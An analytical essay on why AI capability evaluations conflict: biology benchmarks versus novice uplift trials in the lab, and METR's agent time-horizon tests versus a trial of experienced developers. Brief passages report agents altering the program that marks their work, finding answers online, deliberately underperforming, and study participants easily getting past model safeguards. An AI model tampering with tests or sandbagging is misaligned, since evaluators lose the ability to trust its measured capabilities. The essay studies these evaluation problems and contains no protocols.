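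Companies have already begun to consider experts in their risk assessments. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of one model's chemical and biological risks, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though he expects them to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

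This view depends heavily on which results count as credible. If a regulator looks at ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The highest of several uncertain estimates also tends to be too high, because luck helped make it the highest. A regulator could address both problems by quickly repeating any test that gives an alarming result, perhaps withholding the model in the meantime.

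Even a sound result can only settle the question it addresses. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reports that three models from 2024, in conversation, gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They also argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. As evidence, they cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

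Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models are good evidence that the models could state the steps. Nobody in their study did the laboratory work, so they rely on historical cases to claim that a user could carry those steps out. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had newer models and gained no clear benefit. But those novices were not fanatics with unlimited time, so the trial doesn't refute the claim about motivated users. We can therefore use a mismatch argument to reject a quick inference from the strongest result without treating the weaker result as proof of safety.

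### Treating the disagreement as a sign of a fault

The mismatch argument assumes that different tests can give different answers without any of them being wrong. Psychologists, however, often expect tests of the same trait to agree, and they call this agreement convergent validity. If two questionnaires both measure anxiety, people who score high on one should score high on the other. If they don't, something is wrong with at least one questionnaire or with the concept of anxiety behind them.

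The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the idea in 1959, along with a way of checking it. A researcher measures several qualities, each by several methods. For example, they might measure anxiety and sociability, each by questionnaire and by asking the person's friends. The two measures of anxiety should agree with each other, and they should agree more closely than the anxiety and sociability questionnaires do. This second requirement is called discriminant validity. If the two questionnaires agree more closely, the scores may mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

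AI benchmarks largely agree on how models rank. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 scores from a public leaderboard for the 96 model versions that had results on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The twelve included academic questions and four tests of professional work or tool use.

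Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain many correlations. The data supported only one factor under the rule chosen in advance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result for 156 models on ten benchmarks, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variation. The two studies used scores from the same leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm each other.

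If all these tests draw on one broad ability, a model that excels at biology questions should also be good at biology projects and at advising a novice. A trial that finds no benefit would then be surprising and need explaining. Hong and colleagues describe their result as a gap between on-screen benchmarks and real-world usefulness. On this view, a regulator who too quickly accepts that the tests measured different things may miss a flawed test.

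Tests can go wrong in many ways. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did during tests, and compared their findings with other testers' reports. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers online, copied a later version of the code they were supposed to fix, or altered the program that marked their work. Contamination, when test questions and answers appear in a model's training data, similarly inflates the scores of bare models.

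Other scores were too low. On some tests, faulty use of tools accounted for half or more of the failures, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. In one case, a scoring bug lowered a model's result by 16%. Some tests counted a refusal as a failure, which hides the difference between a model that can't do a dangerous task and one that refuses to. Models can also deliberately underperform.

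Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of a simulated airline customer service test had led testers to underestimate agents by nearly 50%, on a measure that counts a task only when the agent succeeds in all five attempts. The pass rate alone would not have revealed this. Logs can separate explanations that look the same in the final score, because they show the error messages from a broken tool or the page where an agent looked up the answer. An uplift trial produces similar records in the participants' conversations with the model, but Righetti notes that someone has to read hundreds of pages to find where the model gave bad advice.

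Small trials can also seem to conflict when their results are compatible. Suppose that in one trial 30 of 100 people succeed with a model and 15 of another 100 succeed without it, an uplift of 15 percentage points that is statistically significant by the usual standard. In a second trial, 24 of 100 succeed with the model and 15 of 100 without it, an uplift of 9 points that is not significant. The headlines would be that the model helps and that it doesn't, but the two estimates differ by only 6 points, well within what chance would produce.

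The correlations used to support the idea of a shared ability compare the order of models, not their level of success. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam, and give novices an uplift of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in a laboratory. The correlation is perfect, yet the model that scores 90% barely helps novices. A high exam score and a small uplift are therefore compatible even if both depend on the same ability.

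Some of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, just as older children tend to have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor in an earlier set of models seemed to stand in for model size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial, so age and size don't explain everything.

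The scores may also reflect more than one ability. Zhu hid each of the four tests of professional and tool-based work in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance, though it disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Benchmarks meant to test the same skill can also disagree. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compared how models ranked on questions from such benchmarks and found that the order sometimes held and sometimes reversed.

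But the main weakness is that all these benchmarks use broadly the same method, a problem Campbell and Fiske would have recognised. In each, a computer gives a model a task and the model works alone. Strong agreement among the benchmarks doesn't show that they would agree with a trial involving people. Until researchers have compared scores with uplift across many models, the correlations are a good reason to expect exams to agree with many agent tests, but a much weaker reason to expect exams to agree with what novices achieve in a laboratory.

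### What would show that the mismatch claim is wrong

A more awkward objection to the mismatch argument is that no result could ever refute it, so it gives us no information about the world. No two tests are identical, so a government that dislikes a result can always name some difference. If someone runs a new test to address that complaint, the government can find another difference.

Most people who made forecasts before the trial didn't expect the gap between the exam and laboratory results. They should have if it had been obvious that the two tests measure different things. The later explanations, such as poor questions from users or a lack of manual skill, may be right, but they deserve suspicion because it is easy to explain a result once you know it.

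The remedy is to make the claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Anyone who says that a difference explains the gap should also predict how much the gap would shrink without it. Someone can then change only that difference and measure the gap again. If the gap stays the same size, the explanation was wrong.

The model that does well on questions about laboratory work may fail to help novices do that work because they ask it poor questions. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with an experienced biologist typing the questions while the novice does the physical work. The comparison group would also get a biologist, to run its internet searches. If the model now makes a large difference, poor questions were at least part of the problem.

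If the model still makes little difference, perhaps the novices lacked the manual skill. Researchers could then ask skilled technicians to follow the model's instructions exactly, without correcting them from their own knowledge. If the technicians succeed, that would show that the instructions were good and the novices couldn't carry them out. If they fail because the instructions are wrong, that would show that the exam overestimated the model's ability to give correct advice about this kind of work. Neither the user nor manual skill would then explain the gap between the exam and the trial, so the conflict would be real.

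The same approach works for agents. If two institutes report very different success rates for what they describe as the same test, they can exchange scaffolds, use the same version of the model, allow the same number of attempts and compare logs. If a large gap persists over enough runs, a difference in what the tests measure can't explain it, and at least one institute is making a mistake.

Such experiments won't always be possible. For example, a company may have withdrawn the model version used in the original trial, which is one reason to keep fixed versions available for research, as Paskov and colleagues suggest. Where nobody can run the matched test, the mismatch explanation remains a guess. Logs or earlier experiments may make it a good guess, but a government shouldn't be able to dismiss an unwelcome result just by pointing out a difference between the tests.

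### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what usually causes the gaps between results. Someone who thinks most gaps come from differences in users and tasks will want better descriptions of each test, while someone who thinks most come from leaked answers, broken tools and small samples will want audits and repeat trials. Both kinds of cause are real, but nobody knows how common each is, because few researchers have run the matched tests that would tell them apart.

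The views also differ on whether an absence of misuse reports counts as evidence. People who favour the evidence closest to the harm have reason to give it some weight, since no evidence is closer than a real attack. To someone who agrees with Krueger, it proves nothing. How much it should count depends on how many reports we would expect if the model were dangerous. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model gives real help to attackers, and that such help would lead to an average of one published case a year. If the model does help, there is still about a 37% chance of seeing no cases in a year, so a year without any should lower our estimate from 50% to about 27%. If we would expect only one case in ten years, the estimate should fall only to about 48%. If we would expect five a year, it should fall below 1%. Few people attempt biological attacks, so an absence of reports is weak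 evidence there. It would be much stronger evidence for common crimes such as online fraud, provided that someone was looking for cases.

Finally, the outcome may depend on how a treaty defines the threshold. If the threshold is a score on a particular exam, a model that reaches the score has crossed it even if no novice ever benefits. If the threshold is how well novices do with the model compared with internet search, the exam matters only as far as it predicts their success. A vaguer threshold, such as "able to give significant help in making a biological weapon", doesn't specify which evidence counts. One panel might then give most weight to the evidence closest to the harm, and clear a model because novices in a trial did no better with it. Another might follow the strongest credible result, and restrict the same model because one expert, with the right tools and enough attempts, had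 got it to succeed.

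## Biology: expert-level test scores and a laboratory trial that found no clear benefit

Biology is the best field for studying such a disagreement because researchers have tested models released around the same time on an exam, with novices at a computer, and with novices in a laboratory.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting virology experiments, and test-takers must pick out all the true statements from a list. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to Righetti's essay for METR (2026).

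The 94% ranks the model against experts, so we can infer little from it about how often the model was right. An answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one. A random guess succeeds one time in 16 when there are four statements and one time in 1,024 when there are ten. Experts averaged only 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. A model can therefore beat nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong. Models working alone scored about 49% and 60% on two other biology tests, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

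This exam measures how well the bare model answers questions that an expert has already written. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice the problem, describe it and carry out the advice, none of which the exam tests.

### Novices at a screen

Those two scores came from a human uplift trial carried out entirely on computers. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran it with SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological disasters. Ten participants from fields such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer coding task each, either with or without models.

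Across all eight sets of tasks, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper's abstract makes this large gain sound larger by describing novices with models as "4.16× more accurate," but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives about 21 to 95, or an accuracy of 18%.

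The distinction matters more when success is common. If half of people can already do a task, an odds ratio of 4.16 means 81% can do it with a model, which is only 1.6 times as many.

Novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored about 49% and novices with models 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were about 60% and 42%. Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Checking an answer may not help someone who can't tell which answer is right.

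The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 28% on it, while the best model alone scored 21% and the average model 11%. The researchers suggest that working with a person may help on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Because there were only 18 questions, a few leaked ones could account for much of the advantage. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models and the average model alone scored almost the same, at 41.3% and 41.1%.

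Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% and the experts scored 22%. But the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, several times as long as the experts had, so part of their lead may come from the extra time.

Models gave novices no benefit on one of the on-screen tasks, a long, expert-level design problem in virology. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference well within chance for about 15 people. The researchers had given every participant the published paper the problem was based on, so the comparison group started with the most useful thing a model could have found for it. With a different comparison group, such as people who had to find the paper themselves, the same problem might have shown a large uplift.

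The models in this study had their usual safeguards on. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting past them. The figure comes from participants' notes and reflections, and it counts everyone who gave no sign of difficulty, including people who may never have mentioned the safeguards. It suggests that the safeguards rarely stopped anyone, but it is weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would have been.

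### Novices at a bench

The 153 novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All took a short course on using AI models before the researchers assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models without safety filters.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a procedure and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as many times as they liked. The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

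Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The result for the whole sequence depends on the nine people who finished it. If two more participants with models had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, putting it ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit laboratory that ran the trial, makes the same point. Few people finish the sequence because they have to succeed at all three tasks, so one or two lucky participants can change which group comes out ahead.

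Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to the models. About 69% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on all of them except the final step of the DNA assembly.

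Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate loss, no effect and more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses far more of the data.

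The researchers had designed the trial for a much easier set of tasks. Pilot work had led them to expect 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish the core sequence. At the success rates that actually occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have nearly doubled completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

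The forecasters mentioned earlier expected more success as well. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median prediction was that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while the practised forecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

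Yet the virologists appear more accurate on uplift. Their two figures imply that models would increase success by about a third, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42 times, while the practised forecasters' figures imply a doubling. These comparisons are crude because they divide one median by another, and there were only 17 virologists. Still, which forecasters did better depends on whether we score them on how many novices would succeed or on how much the models would help.

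### What changed between the screen and the bench

Models multiplied the odds of success by about four on computer-based tasks but gave no clear benefit in the laboratory. We can check which parts of the probability expression introduced earlier could explain this difference.

Participants in both studies used o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and those in the laboratory trial also got GPT-5 partway through. Both comparison groups could use the internet but not AI. Safeguards can't explain the difference in results, because they were on in the study that found the large benefit and off in the laboratory trial.

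The participants differed somewhat, in ways that should have helped the laboratory group. Half of the laboratory group were studying a biological subject, while none of the ten people who answered most of the on-screen questions had a biology degree. The laboratory participants also had up to 156 hours in total and the promise of a bonus for completing the study. The remaining possible explanations for the different results are the task, the way each study scored it, and chance.

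Chance can explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Novices without models had similarly low success rates in the two studies, 5% and 6.6%. If models had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 in the laboratory too, about 23% of the people with models, or 17 to 18 people, would have finished the core sequence. Only four did. The on-screen estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Its lowest value would predict about 12 finishers, which is only just compatible with the laboratory result. The effect could therefore be the same size in both studies only if chance had shifted both results a long way in opposite directions.

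The difference in tasks is the better explanation, but it could have affected the results in several ways. Experts write the on-screen questions, which contain most of the information the model needs. In the laboratory, a novice has to supply that information, and Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, though this comparison is weak because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

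The coding tasks may also have inflated the models' results. The largest gain in the on-screen study came on a task about DNA fragments, where novices scored 78% with models and 17% without. The task comes from ABC-Bench, a set in which every task requires programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that models outperformed human experts on that set most consistently in coding, and were closer to expert level where the work required biological creativity. The novices' 61-percentage-point gain may therefore have come mostly from the models' programming ability.

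These results don't show whether the laboratory participants failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave them poor help. The original paper reports that models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA assembly, which may have contributed to failures on that task. It was the only task whose final step the group with models did not complete more often than the internet group.

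### Wrong advice before anyone picked up a pipette

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND followed up that hint in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They compared participants' conversations with the models against the participants' laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the start of the DNA assembly, when participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. This step involves reading sequences and can be done entirely on a computer, so it is the sort of step where a model ought to help most.

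In the original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. Going by those figures, nearly everyone who requested materials had a good plan and most of them failed at the lab work, which would make hands-on skill the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method.

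| Stage (group with models only) | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to have models | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not checked | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with an apparently workable plan | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The number of successes is the same in both columns, but the number of people who had a real chance of succeeding in the lab differs. Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 were working from a plan that could not have produced the right DNA, however well they carried it out. The other 17 had a workable plan.

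The 41% probably overstates novices' practical skill, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful or persistent, and so more likely to succeed in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore write that the rate could be "as high as" 41%, and point out that those with the wrong plan might have failed anyway. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have made the correct DNA, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. So better advice at this one step might have doubled the success rate, but most people would still have failed.

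A wrong plan does not prove that the model gave wrong advice, because some participants may have ignored a good answer or left out information the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice and handled low-quality prompts much worse than newer models. Both the models' errors and the way novices used them therefore contributed to the wrong plans.

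The recount also covers only the people who had models. The internet group completed the DNA assembly at least as often, and its members may have chosen the wrong pieces just as often. The recount is therefore good evidence about why so few people with models succeeded, but it explains why they did no better than the internet group only if correct advice would have put them ahead. That is plausible, since nobody can look up the answer to a made-to-order sequence problem on a website, but it remains an assumption until someone recounts the internet group in the same way.

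SecureBio helped run the on-screen study, and its staff helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has an interest in an explanation that preserves the importance of such tests. But the recount relies on notebooks that participants wrote before anyone had a reason to slant them, and the finding that models gave wrong advice is, if anything, a reason to trust the models' test scores less.

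### How much protection comes from inexperience

The recount became part of an older argument about tacit knowledge. If novices can't grow viruses because they lack practical skill, a model that can only supply words adds little danger, and the laboratory trial seems to confirm this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* counts specialised expertise and tacit knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, but concludes that models may be lowering these barriers.

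Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the phrase “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or within weeks without it, that learning to run a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real obstacle, but they think biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on lack of laboratory experience as a protection. As evidence that the basics can be learned, they cite the 7,500 students, some in high school, who compete each year to engineer biological systems.

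The laboratory trial is more relevant than the example of students in a competition, because those students usually have teachers and a lone attacker might not. The trial gives some support to Jia and colleagues. Within eight weeks, more than half of the novices without models learned to keep human cells alive, a skill many people had assumed requires a mentor. At least 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA assembly also managed the handwork. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, so learning each technique is much easier than combining them.

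The setting also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified the DNA assembly. Participants did each task separately and did not have to use what they made in one task for the next. Passing every task would therefore not have shown that a participant could set up a laboratory or complete such a project from beginning to end. The work was harder in other ways, because the trial ended after eight weeks and participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help.

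The dispute is partly about which skills the threat requires. If basic techniques and a good written plan are enough, the recount is alarming, because it suggests that the plan was a large part of what novices lacked, and models are getting better at writing plans. If success also depends on judgement that takes years to develop, a better plan would help less. Seventeen people failed even with a workable plan, so something besides planning mattered, but we can't tell from the published counts whether they lacked dexterity, judgement or just time.

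### What models from 2026 can do

Models have improved since the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and now recommend the correct pieces and method for the DNA assembly. Newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters a great deal for novices. Both improvements should increase uplift if someone repeats the trial.

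Further scores on older exams can add little information. SecureBio tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, before its release and with biological filters off. The model exceeded all the human expert scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. Its results on agent tasks were strong but less conclusive. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that the researchers thought most relevant to real risks, so a rise in the average score may understate the improvement on those tasks.

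Newer tests come closer to laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks a model to plan a DNA assembly, which is much closer than answering a virology question to the step where the novices failed. A simulator follows the plan until it reaches an error that would stop the work. But the model responds to one fixed request from a scientist, and it can't ask what materials are available or revise the plan after a failed attempt. *BenchBench-Cloning* also acknowledges that it doesn't measure whether the model's help improves laboratory results. It could still be a good test of whether models make the same planning errors they made in 2025, at least when an expert is asking.

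OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. Existing tests tend to use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Everyday data includes ambiguous images and failed experiments, and a novice would have to show a model the same kind of data. But the tasks supply the data, which a novice would first have to produce by running the experiment well enough.

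OpenAI also moves away from exams in its system card for GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of the card's exploratory biology tests. The first uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The second measures whether a model can invent new computational methods for biology, and the third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. All three concern what a model could contribute to research, and none includes a novice, so even excellent results would not answer the question studied in the 2025 trial. The tests are more informative about help for experts or about automated laboratories.

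In one experiment, a robot did the laboratory work instead of a novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from the same generation as those in the trial, wrote the instructions the robot used to assemble DNA from pieces. The robot succeeded in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the results.

This resembles the matched test suggested earlier, in which technicians follow a model's instructions exactly without correcting them, as a robot does. The robot's success suggests that a model from 2025 could give sound instructions for some laboratory work, and that the novices' difficulty came partly from how they did the lab work or what they asked the model. But the researchers kept showing the model error messages until its program ran, and they had already chosen a protocol, whereas the novices had to work out both the pieces and the method. Three successes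 are also very few, since a robot that worked only 37% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

In this case the result was better in the real laboratory than in the computer simulation. *ABC-Bench* suggests that the model did not always check its own work in the simulation, while in the laboratory someone kept running the program until the errors were gone.

Nobody seems to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models, so we don't know how much of the improvement in planning carries over to laboratory work.

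### How much of the gap each explanation covers

Nearly all of the gap between "outperforms 94% of virologists" and "5.2% completed the sequence" exists because the two figures measure different things. The first ranks a model's answers against experts' answers, and the second is the share of novices who finished weeks of practical work. The figures would be far apart even if every model's advice had been perfect, because people who had never worked in a laboratory would still have to do the work. Some of the gap appears before any laboratory work, since novices using the models scored only half as high on the molecular biology questions as the models did alone.

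Model error explains a large part of the failure at the DNA assembly, and the mismatch argument looks weakest here. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their high scores on benchmarks that included planning DNA assemblies, yet the models gave bad advice on the same kind of work. One possible defense of the argument is that experts had written the benchmark questions, while novices asked vague ones, and the greater sensitivity of 2025 models to poor prompts supports it. But if a model is right only when an expert asks, its score does not show that weakness, and officials who read the score as a measure of help for novices would have been wrong.

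Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations with a cheaper version of the earlier test in which a biologist types the questions. A biologist would rewrite the questions that participants typed, adding all the necessary information, and the researchers would give both versions to the 2025 models. If the models still chose the wrong pieces when given the rewritten questions, the benchmarks had overestimated their ability.

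Part of the apparent conflict is due to chance, which is harder to see. The headline figures of 5.2% with models and 6.6% without seem to suggest that models made novices worse at the core sequence, but they probably did not, and the pooled estimate points to a modest benefit on individual tasks. It would therefore be inaccurate to shorten "no clear benefit" to "no benefit". The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 also makes it unlikely that models from mid-2025 tripled novices' success under those conditions.

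These shares can't be expressed as percentages because the three explanations overlap. For example, a novice who asks a vague question, gets a wrong answer and contaminates the sample has failed for more than one reason. The explanations also have different implications for newer models. Larger trials would reduce the noise, and better models may already have corrected much of the bad advice, but people will still need to do the work by hand unless robots take it over.

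After learning the trial's results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core sequence if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. They made those predictions before the recount of the notebooks. Given the recount, anyone who took the original result as proof that practical skill was the main obstacle has reason to expect a somewhat higher percentage.

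## Software work: capable agents and slower developers

In 2025, tests of AI agents on software work seemed to conflict with a trial with human developers. METR ran both within a few months, partly with the same model, and acknowledged that the results were to some extent in tension. In laboratory work, some gap between a model's exam scores and a novice's results was likely, because a model can't use a pipette. Software has no such barrier, since an agent can read, change and run code by itself.

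### What METR found in early 2025

The agent tests measured how long a task an agent could handle. METR timed people on software tasks, had agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how the agents' success rate fell as tasks took people longer. An agent's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks where the curve puts the agent's success rate at 50%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, reached about an hour.

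An agent with a one-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The trend covered only software tasks that a program can score, and METR regretted not making this clearer, since many readers thought it covered all tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, so one more success would raise an agent's score there by 7 percentage points. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

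The trial with people ran from February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from software projects they regularly worked on. The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

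Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. METR considered the developers' misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown, because even the most favourable end of the interval, a 2% slowdown, was far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

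### Four differences and a worked example

Both studies used models that are now long out of date, but the conflict is still useful to examine because the differences between the studies are easy to list.

| | Agent tests | Trial with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | mostly self-contained | real work on projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code |
| Who did the work | an agent alone | a developer, free to use AI or not |
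| What counted as finished | a program accepted the result | the developer was satisfied and had made any changes a reviewer wanted |
| Human comparison | contractors new to the code | contributors with an average of five years on the project |

The agent tests also measured a success rate, while the trial measured a difference between two times. A fairly capable agent could still slow an expert down. Suppose it correctly completes half of the tasks it attempts. A developer spends 10 minutes explaining each task and 15 minutes checking the result, then does the task by hand if the agent has failed. If a task takes an hour by hand, the average time with the agent is 55 minutes (25 + half of 60), which saves 5 minutes. An expert who knows the code might need only 40 minutes by hand, and would average 45 minutes with the agent (25 + half of 40), which is about 12% slower. If the agent's success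 rate rose to 80%, the expert's average would fall to 33 minutes, 7 minutes less than by hand.

The numbers in this example are invented, but experts do have a large advantage. In its work on task length, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a project as its maintainers, the people responsible for its code. An hour of a contractor's time could therefore correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's. The trial also provided some evidence for this explanation, since AI slowed developers less on tasks they were less familiar with.

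It is less obvious why developers worked more slowly with AI. They could have ignored it whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was helping. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see where the time went. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. Inexperience with Cursor may also have contributed, because only 44% had used it before. The researchers examined 20 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine.

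### The same work under two kinds of scoring

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) isolated one of the differences, the scoring. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR first ran automatic tests that the agent had not seen, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions. METR staff then read a sample of the agent's work and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial changes.

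The agent passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR read 15 of its submissions and found that the project could not have accepted any of them without changes.

The 38% covers more runs than the 15 that METR read, so it slightly exaggerates the contrast. Of those 15 submissions, four passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function. Both methods scored the same submissions, so only the scoring can explain why four passed the automatic tests and none passed METR's review.

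Four is a small sample, though. If reviewers would accept half of all work that passes the tests, they would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all four. The result is therefore just about compatible with METR's later finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes from more recent agents.

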